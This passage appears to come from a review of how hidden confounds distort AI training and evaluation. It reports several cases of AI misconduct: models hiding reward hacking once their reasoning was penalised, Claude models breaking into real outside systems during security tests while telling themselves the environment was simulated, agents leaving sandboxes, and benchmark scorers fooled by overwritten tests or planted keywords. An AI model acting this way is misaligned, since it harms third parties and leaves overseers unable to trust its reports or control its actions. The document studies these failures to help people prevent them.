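As in PPO, a positive weight makes an action more likely and a negative one less likely, but here every step of an attempt gets the same weight. Suppose the model tries a factual question eight times. It searches the web in four attempts and answers correctly, and it guesses in the other four and is wrong. The correct attempts get a weight of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so searching becomes more likely. But the algorithm does not distinguish steps that helped from steps that didn't, so if a successful attempt included a pointless calculation, training reinforces that too. It also does not identify which part of the prompt made searching a good idea.

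Incidental features can enter training environments in many ways. All the factual questions may come from one source and share its wording or format. Developers may offer a calculator only in tasks that need one, so its presence predicts that using it will help. A file left over from an earlier attempt may contain the answer. The scorer may favour a certain tone, or accept work that does not do the task. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes tests in which the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less often on complex tasks than other models did.

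### A label that set off web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the prompts of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 difficult math problems from the DeepMath collection. The model could search the web and run Python code. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, compared each final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Training covered each question only about twice, with eight attempts each time.

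In each run, the group added one of three cues to every factual question and left the mathematics problems unchanged. The cues were a label that made the question look like an entry in a web index, the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction to put the final answer between two tags. None of them indicates whether a question requires a search.

The group then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and calculated

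Δ = P(search | problem, cue) − P(search | problem).

For a sound policy, this difference is zero. The test problems came from DeepMath and from GSM8K, an easier set that the group had not used in training.

| Cue | Problems | Searched, with cue | Searched, without | Correct, with cue | Correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
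| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |

Before training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of these problems, whether or not they had a cue. After the model was trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue raised its search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. The large increases therefore came from training with the cue.

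A developer who checked only the answers could easily miss this. The web-index label made the model search on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems, but accuracy fell by just 1.4 points, because the model can ignore the search results and solve the problem anyway. Such searches mainly waste time and money. The answer-tag instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy by 11.8 points but raised the search rate by only 9.5 points, so the searches explain only part of the drop.

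### Why the Python cues had little effect

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They added programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems, then tested whether these cues made the model run Python on factual questions. The cues changed how often it did so by between −0.3 and +5.2 points, compared with −0.7 to +5.3 for models trained without cues, so there was no sign of a shortcut.

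The group's explanation is that the model had learned to search but not to use Python. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Alternatively, the programming cues might have been weaker, so the group swapped the cues to separate the two explanations. Programming cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, even though they coincided with searching as reliably as the web-index label had. Search cues on mathematics problems did not lead to unnecessary use of Python either.

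Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well, and that it is much stronger if the cue's meaning fits the tool. This effect of meaning distinguishes language models from the game agents, which started with no associations. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text in which words like "web index" appear near sources and links, which may make such a label easier to connect with searching.

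The first point is based on only two tools, and a simpler explanation is that searching increased reward and running Python did not. On the factual test questions, training without cues raised accuracy from about 25% to 55%. On DeepMath, accuracy was 58% before training and 56% after. GRPO strengthens only behaviour that does better than other attempts at the same task, so Python calls probably added little reward that training could attach to a cue. The group warns that agents may become more susceptible to shortcuts as they improve, which may be true, but testing it would take more tools and models. The group also trained only once in each condition, and results can depend heavily on the random seed, as they did for the maze agents that looked for coloured lines.

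The group also varied how often the answer-tag instruction was paired with factual questions. The effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when they were paired 100% of the time, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, and it disappeared at 70%. Each rate was tested in a single run, so the exact threshold is uncertain. In CoinRun, by comparison, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference.

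### A penalty for unnecessary calls

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 Nano a second job. For each tool call, it received the question, the name of the tool and what the model had entered, and judged whether a competent model could have answered without the call. The reward became

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

A correct answer with one pointless search now earns 0.5 instead of 1. With three pointless searches, it earns −0.5, less than a wrong answer earns without tool use.

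Models trained this way searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without the cue. When the cue was present, they were more accurate than models trained without cues in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, they got 55.2% right and the others 59.0%. Developers can also use the penalty without knowing what the cue is.

However, the published results for this reward cover only mathematics, where the ideal number of searches is zero, so an agent that had stopped searching would have done equally well. To show that the agent had learned when to search, the group would also need to report the agent's results on factual questions. The judge is also a new part of the training environment, and the agent can learn to depend on the judge's mistakes.

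### Misleading patterns in memory

An agent can also acquire a shortcut without training. Many agents save records of past tasks and look up similar ones later, so a misleading pattern in the records can affect what they do. One example in *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses household tasks in a text-based simulation. When the task is to heat something, the memory system retrieves old episodes that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The type of task causes both, but the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved episode mentions one.

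In that example the records include the common cause. The study also covers common causes that nobody recorded, such as a user's unstated preference, and collider bias, which comes from the way a system selects what to save. Suppose an agent saves an episode if it succeeded or involved a particular tool. Half of its episodes succeed and half involve the tool, and the two are unrelated. Out of 100 episodes, it saves 75. All 25 saved episodes without the tool succeeded, but only 25 of the 50 with it did, so the memory makes a harmless tool look harmful.

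The study searched recorded tasks for pairs of features that were correlated although neither could have caused the other, and built test questions around them. It then tested three language models with four memory systems. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the household tasks. The last three columns show how often the model's reasoning followed the misleading pattern.

| Memory system | Success on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Collider bias |
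|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system improved the model's ordinary performance but also made it easier to mislead, and AriGraph had the largest effect on both. According to the study, these systems determine relevance by association, so a system that is good at finding useful episodes is also good at finding misleading ones. Retrieving fewer episodes would reduce both the benefit and the risk.

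These percentages do not show how often memory misleads agents in everyday use, because the study chose questions that would trigger the patterns. The study's design also guarantees part of the gap, since a model without memory has no misleading episodes to retrieve. The study calls unrecorded common causes the dominant weakness, but for Qwen they were the worst of the three problems in only 8 of the 16 combinations of memory system and task set, while collider bias was the worst in 7.

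Memory can also make a mistake self-reinforcing. An ordinary prompt affects one conversation, but a saved episode remains available. When the agent acts on that episode, it saves the result as another episode that seems to support the same action. This resembles policy confounding, in which an agent's own routine creates the correlation, but it can happen without training. Accuracy fell over the steps following a misleading retrieval, though it sometimes partly recovered.

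The study's remedy, CAMEL, therefore works both when the agent saves an episode and when it looks one up. Memory systems often represent each episode as a list of numbers. When the agent saves an episode, CAMEL removes the part of the list that reflects the shared context rather than the episode's own content. When the agent looks one up, CAMEL alters the numbers slightly in ways that should not matter, and ranks an episode lower if its relevance changes. *The Trap of Trajectory* reports that this reduced all three problems and preserved or improved performance on ordinary tasks.

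### Ambiance in restaurant reviews

Consistency training is one candidate for a general-purpose method of removing shortcuts that nobody has identified. It rewards a model for giving consistent answers, for example when it is asked the same question several times or in different formats. This takes little human effort because nobody has to supply correct answers.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave open models a known fault by training them on flawed data, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. For one fault, they used restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" went with sentiment scores of 3 or 4. They reversed this link in the test, so a model that relied on the word would do badly.

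Five of the methods had the model produce its own training answers. In one, the model wrote three answers and kept the one it assigned the highest probability. In another, it kept an answer only if it gave an equivalent one when asked to reason step by step or to reply in a structured format. Across 173 runs, these methods reduced reliance on the ambiance shortcut half of the time, the same as chance, and the average change was less than 4 percentage points. Results varied widely between runs, so a developer who tried one of these methods once could have seen a clear improvement or deterioration.

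The same methods did systematically affect other faults. In 63% of runs they reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. They reduced sycophancy, here meaning the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer, in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. If so, it might have strengthened a well-learned shortcut, but it did not.

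It is less surprising that the methods failed to remove the reliance on surface cues. A model that judges reviews by the word "ambiance" can give the same answer when someone repeats the question or changes the format, because the word is still there. Consistent answers therefore don't show whether the model used what the review says about the food.

Two other methods target the cue directly by pairing prompts that contain a misleading feature with prompts that do not. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the same response to both. It reduced reliance on the shortcut in 14 of 20 runs, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 13.2 points. Activation consistency training instead teaches the model to have the same internal activity for both prompts. It reduced reliance in only 6 of 20 runs, and the average rose by 9.5 points. A split at least as uneven as 14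 to 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so neither result is strong evidence. Both methods also require knowing the misleading feature in advance.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text, often with another model, because when a model is about to cheat, its reasoning frequently mentions it. The wording is only a sign of the behaviour, so a scorer that penalises the wording can lead the model to keep cheating without mentioning it.

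Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

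During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the drop in hacking terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and hacks it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of only about 10%. The much larger drop in hacking terms suggests that the model also used fewer such terms when it did mention a hack.

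In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it does not show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned to exploit its tasks.

Similar errors have affected production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of its model Claude Mythos to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6.

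During some of the training for recent OpenAI systems, the models that scored them could read their reasoning. OpenAI published an analysis of whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and concluded that it had not. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly supports that conclusion. Google's result may have differed because its penalty applied to the reasoning itself, whereas a scorer that can read the reasoning but judges only the answer puts little pressure on the wording.

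According to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google now avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use the monitors' findings to fix its training environments so that they offer fewer opportunities to cheat.

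## Security tests that were connected to the real internet

Tests can contain hidden confounds even outside training. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, when the model could reach the real internet. The models broke into outside organisations' systems, and one also published a harmful software package. Anthropic first explained that the models had believed this description of their situation. It largely withdrew the explanation after experiments in which researchers changed the evidence the models saw and checked whether their actions changed.

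### Four exercises and an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts stated that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew.

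The incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Most of the exercises also had a second fault.

| Model | Runs | What else was unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target |
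| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise pointed to a public software registry |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours |

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit the task as soon as it found that its target was unreachable, and tried to quit seven more times later in the run.

### Searching old transcripts

Nobody noticed the incidents as they happened. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did during a run. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, by the next day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not detected anything.

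The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff found another set of runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. It first checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

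The wider search is fairly good evidence that those records contain no other similar incidents. It does not show that the behaviour is rare under the same conditions, because few of the 481 million runs can have had an open connection, an instruction to attack something and a flag that was out of reach.

### Two explanations

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that runs a test. The models' task was to attack a target, and Anthropic had told them that nothing outside the exercise was reachable. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a system that looks real may still be part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. Opus 4.7 fitted this account less well, because it recognised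 that its target was real and continued anyway.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still says that the setup contributed, but it also identifies two faults in the models. The September assessment calls these biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also conceded that it should not have used what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

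The original transcripts cannot settle the matter. A model that the prompt has misled will write that its surroundings are simulated and carry on. A model that would have carried on in any case may write the same thing. The two explanations differ in what they predict if the evidence changes. If a mistaken belief was responsible, then

P(harmful action | signs of a real system) < P(harmful action | signs of a simulation),

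and the gap should be large. If the model was going to continue regardless, the two probabilities should be about equal.

### Rerunning a transcript with different evidence

Anthropic estimated these probabilities by resampling. Researchers cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. When they wanted more than one further step, another Claude model simulated the computer's responses. A language model then judged whether each continuation included the action. Editing the transcript is the same kind of intervention that Pfungst made with the horse Hans.

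The researchers took Mythos 5's transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package and inserted technical details, such as security certificates, that looked either real or fake. With the realistic details, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

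The table shows how often each model continued in the main experiments. The research model counts as continuing if it did not back off within ten steps of the point where it had originally recognised a real company.

| Model | Edit | Continued without the edit | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Research model | Signs that the company was fictitious | 94.5% | 100% |
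| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the system was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

For Mythos 5, the result weakens the July explanation but doesn't rule it out. Certainty did make a difference: when the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model may also have thought it unlikely that a target was real, even when it wrote that it might be. But a model that continues despite that possibility accepts a risk of harming strangers for the sake of an exercise, which is what Anthropic means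 by recklessness.

The research model looks worse than it did in July, when its decision to stop seemed to show good judgment, because it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten steps, it would have stopped within 100 steps about 43% of the time. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. Adding a neutral sentence to the model's reasoning raised the stopping rate to 14%, while adding a statement that the system was real raised it to 100%. Inserting text therefore had some effect of its own, but a comparatively small one.

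Neither explanation fits Opus 4.7 well. When researchers asked it at various points whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system, apparently because the system was reachable and had the right name. Evidence about permission therefore had a large effect, unlike evidence that the company was real, which had none. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model always admitted that nobody had, but it raised the question on its own in only 1.5% of reruns.

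The experiments also support part of the July account. In one experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. The incident would probably not have happened if the model had had a working way to end the task.

### Momentum

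A rerun starts in the middle of a long task, after the model has chosen a course, so it measures whether new evidence can change that course rather than what the model would have done with the evidence from the beginning.

Reminding a model of the task's scope seems to work better when the reminder is recent. Researchers inserted reminders near harmful actions in Mythos 5's transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one turn of its own activity, and 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the research model.

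The model's answers about its situation changed in a similar way. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in about 88% of its answers shortly after it decided to publish the package, but the figure fell to about 15% by the 250th action and close to zero by the time it published. Software condensed the earlier transcript twice during the run to save space. After the second time, the figure jumped back to about 40%, although the outside world had not changed.

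### Was the model entitled to trust the prompt?

Anthropic's most striking evidence of bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the original run one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

This comparison exaggerates the bias. The separate copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model did not address the matter in 27% of its actions. The copies also did not see the prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each output is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, the model should still think there is only a 3% chance that the system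 is real. Without the prompt, it would be reasonable to think the same output came from a real system.

But the careful reasoner should trust the prompt less as evidence accumulates, and should be 99.8% sure that the system is real after ten independent outputs of this kind. The outputs in the run were not fully independent, since a good replica of the internet would reproduce many realistic signs at once, but Mythos 5 saw far more than ten. It never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real. The research model did run such tests, and it counted 31% of the evidence from them as real, compared with 66% for separate copies. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of reruns. Because the research model was considering the question directly, its results are a fairer comparison and better evidence of bias.

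There are also weak signs that Mythos 5's written reasoning did not match its internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain false details, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

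### Repeating the incident in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. A language model acting as an automated auditor created the simulated environment and tried to bring out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

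In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. These results give little support for a steady trend, since the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%. Anthropic warns against reading much into the models' exact order, which depends on details of the auditor. The auditor also actively looks for failures, which raises the rates, and nobody knows how often the same conditions occur in ordinary use.

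A more basic difficulty is that when models wrote that something about the situation was fake, they were wrong in the incidents but right in the replication. In the replication, a model may have noticed, for example, that messages supposedly from people read as if a language model had written them. Every harmful run included a statement that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people or programs it met for actors or bots. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

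The replication therefore has its own hidden confound. A model could score 31% because it talks itself into believing what is convenient, or because it correctly recognises a simulation and acts accordingly. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world for this reason.

### What training may have taught

The models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations. An agent that guesses during training that a website is fake will usually be right, and nothing it does there harms anyone. The correlation between a setting looking artificial and actions in it being harmless would then be spurious, and it would fail when the agent meets a real setting that looks artificial.

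Anthropic found some evidence of this in Mythos 5's training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest action by claiming that the website or application was fake. In one, it used a colleague's payment card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a test environment anyway. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable.

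But the behaviour became less common as training continued, which suggests that reward was not steadily reinforcing it. Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it found that a different mix of training environments could help. Some of its environments set a deliberately impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. In a later experiment, researchers took a version of Mythos 5 saved halfway through training and trained it with a wider range of such environments. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, it averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake.

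The prompt's wording also matters. In August, Anthropic advised the organisations that test its models to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access when it does, every sign of a connection contradicts the prompt, and the obvious explanation is that the connection is simulated. An instruction not to access the internet applies whether or not the connection is open.

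### When a setup looks like a test

If a system can tell a test from real use, its test results may not show how it will behave outside the test. Ofria's digital organisms "played dead" in his test, which they could detect because its numbers were always the same. A language model can use many more signs to detect a test, including implausible dates, invented company names and tasks that seem designed to elicit bad behavior.

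Results from recent Claude models are hard to interpret for this reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a program is not supposed to leave. Most tasks could be solved only by leaving it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Some of the improvement could therefore come from recognising the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

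Another Anthropic test, Siren, gave models routine tasks and left useful resources just outside the permitted area. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Mythos 5 misused these resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series were between 0.6% and 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to get around them. The decline appears in both tests, so it probably isn't an accident of one set of tasks. However, both tests used artificial scenarios, and a model that recognised such scenarios could do well on both.

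Developers cannot simply adjust the scores for this effect, because it can work in either direction. In the simulated capture-the-flag exercise, models that thought the situation was fake behaved worse, so the test may overstate the danger. If a model instead behaves well because it suspects someone is watching, a test would understate the danger.

Evidence from real use avoids this problem, but it comes only after people have started using the model. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognised tests. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, and was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

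### METR's investigation

Anthropic was studying its own models in the experiments on the four incidents, and its explanation changed considerably in six weeks. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it, and by September it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on incidents but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

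As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents, though it has published other work on Anthropic. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a section of the company's August risk report, relying only on the report itself. A November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from the investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

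## Checks on the environment and data before training

A script that requested a public web page would have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's security exercises before any model ran. Developers can look for many other faults before training. They can test the tasks and the scorer, search the data for suspicious patterns, or vary the environment's accidental features so that a system cannot rely on them.

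### Agents that should fail

The easiest check is to run an agent that clearly lacks the skill a task is meant to require. Developers need only the environment and its scorer, and they can compare the resulting score with a real agent's.

| Agent | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | The scorer accepts an empty answer or an unchanged environment |
| Acts at random | Guessing, or simply reaching the end, earns points |
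| Repeats a fixed sequence | Events come in a predictable order |
| Lacks an essential input | Something else gives the answer away |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) tested an agent that does nothing on τ-bench, which measures whether customer-service agents follow a company's rules. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks that an agent based on the language model GPT-4o had passed. In some tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, but the scorer checks only that the database is unchanged. Repeating the test does not screen out an agent that does nothing, because it passes the same tasks every time.

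A real agent that looks up the ticket and then refuses a forbidden request deserves to pass, so Zhu and colleagues are too harsh in describing the 38% as the amount by which τ-bench overestimates performance. But the total score combines feasible and forbidden requests. An agent that scores 38% on the airline tasks might have refused every forbidden request and completed none of the feasible ones, or completed 61% of the feasible ones and wrongly granted every forbidden one. Scoring the two kinds of request separately would distinguish these cases.

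Real agents also sometimes pass without doing the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a book chapter. It read the file and stopped without writing anything, and the scorer gave it full credit.

*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of interactive behavioural experiments, tested its scoring with a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. After an early run showed that the script met several scoring criteria too easily, the researchers tightened two, dropped one and replaced another. They also stopped counting measures on which the script did well just by responding instantly. In the next run, of 100 sessions, the script met each criterion in fewer than half of them. Its overall score still averaged 31.31, partly because it got full marks for always reaching the end. That average, rather than zero, is the right baseline for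 judging a model's score.

Testing a fixed script takes just as little effort. In the food experiment with alternating items, a script that ate every other item would have gotten every decision right or every decision wrong, and either result would have exposed the pattern.

A task may still have a shortcut even if all these trivial agents score low, because many shortcuts take some skill. The agents that ignored the coin in CoinRun still had to get past the enemies. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* gives an example from CoreWars, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. An agent had to write one robust program, but the test ran 100 rounds against a single opponent and let the program keep its memory between rounds. The agent therefore wrote a program that tried two ready-made strategies, counted which won more often and stuck with that one, which no trivial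 agent would have done. The study recommends using random opponents and clearing the memory after each round.

Trivial agents also cannot detect impossible tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend a program that solves every task automatically, which proves that each one has a solution. They found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, had broken because the websites had changed. This lowered a leading agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

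Reading failed runs is another way to find impossible tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that scorers had marked as failures to determine whether the agent really failed, the scorer rejected good work, or the task was broken. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looks for gaps between the prompt and the hidden tests, such as a function that the tests require but the prompt never mentions. Such a gap could make even a highly skilled agent fail.

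### Scorers that accept the wrong thing

Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience to write a checklist for finding weaknesses in benchmarks. It requires the task files, the scorer's code and some trial runs. The user checks whether an agent can succeed if and only if it has the intended skill, whether the scorer recognises success when it occurs, and whether the developers report known flaws and the results of trivial agents. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in the tasks, seven in the scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

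SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. The password stopped agents from reading the tests but not from overwriting them. An agent that replaced them with a test that always passes would score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

KernelBench is a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, and it checks the programs on random inputs. Some tasks take the average of a softmax, an operation that turns *n* numbers into shares adding up to 1. That average is always 1/*n*, so a program that ignores its input and returns 1/*n* would pass. The benchmark also never varied the shape of the input or its layout in memory. Added tests for such cases showed that the share of correct programs was about 31 percentage points lower than reported.

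CVE-Bench tests attacks on websites. One attack makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right. The scorer looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated the results by 32.5%. The group found another fault when agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often. The attack was meant to make the website contact a target server, but agents could reach that server directly from the same network.

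Filling in the checklist takes judgment. Zhu and colleagues gave KernelBench full marks for having no known vulnerabilities in its implementation, although they noted under another item that an agent's program might read the correct answers from memory. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), earlier audits mostly checked the task files, the scorer's verdicts or the agents' own reports, but every score also depends on the tools working as described.

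### Withholding an essential input

Language researchers popularised partial-input tests around 2018. In one common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed that a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence could get 67% right on one standard dataset, compared with about 33% for guessing. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as often using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction.

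The same test works for questions about pictures. Developers give the model only the text and count how many of its answers are still correct. Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on robot policies by withholding the instructions.

A model may do badly without the picture only because it hasn't been trained on the clues in the text. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends a stricter version. The designers divide the test questions into parts, train a model on the text of all but one part, and test it on the remaining part, repeating this until they have tested every part. This training raised a model's score without pictures by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, two benchmarks that build questions from templates.

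On MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge, the training helped little, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures, probably by using prior knowledge or reasoning for many of them. The two benchmarks need different remedies. Removing the questions with the strongest clues lowered a trained model's score without pictures on VSI-Bench from 44.7 to 32.0, but on MMMU, removing questions this way worked no better than removing them at random.

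*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes testing several models without the pictures and deleting every question that any of them gets right. This also deletes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If each question has four options and five models guess independently, only about 24% of the questions survive, even if none contains a clue. The surviving questions also depend on which models took part, so adding a model changes the benchmark.

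Partial-input tests work only if developers can remove the intended feature and leave the cue in place. Taking away a whole photograph removes both the object and its background, so the test cannot show whether a model relies on the background.

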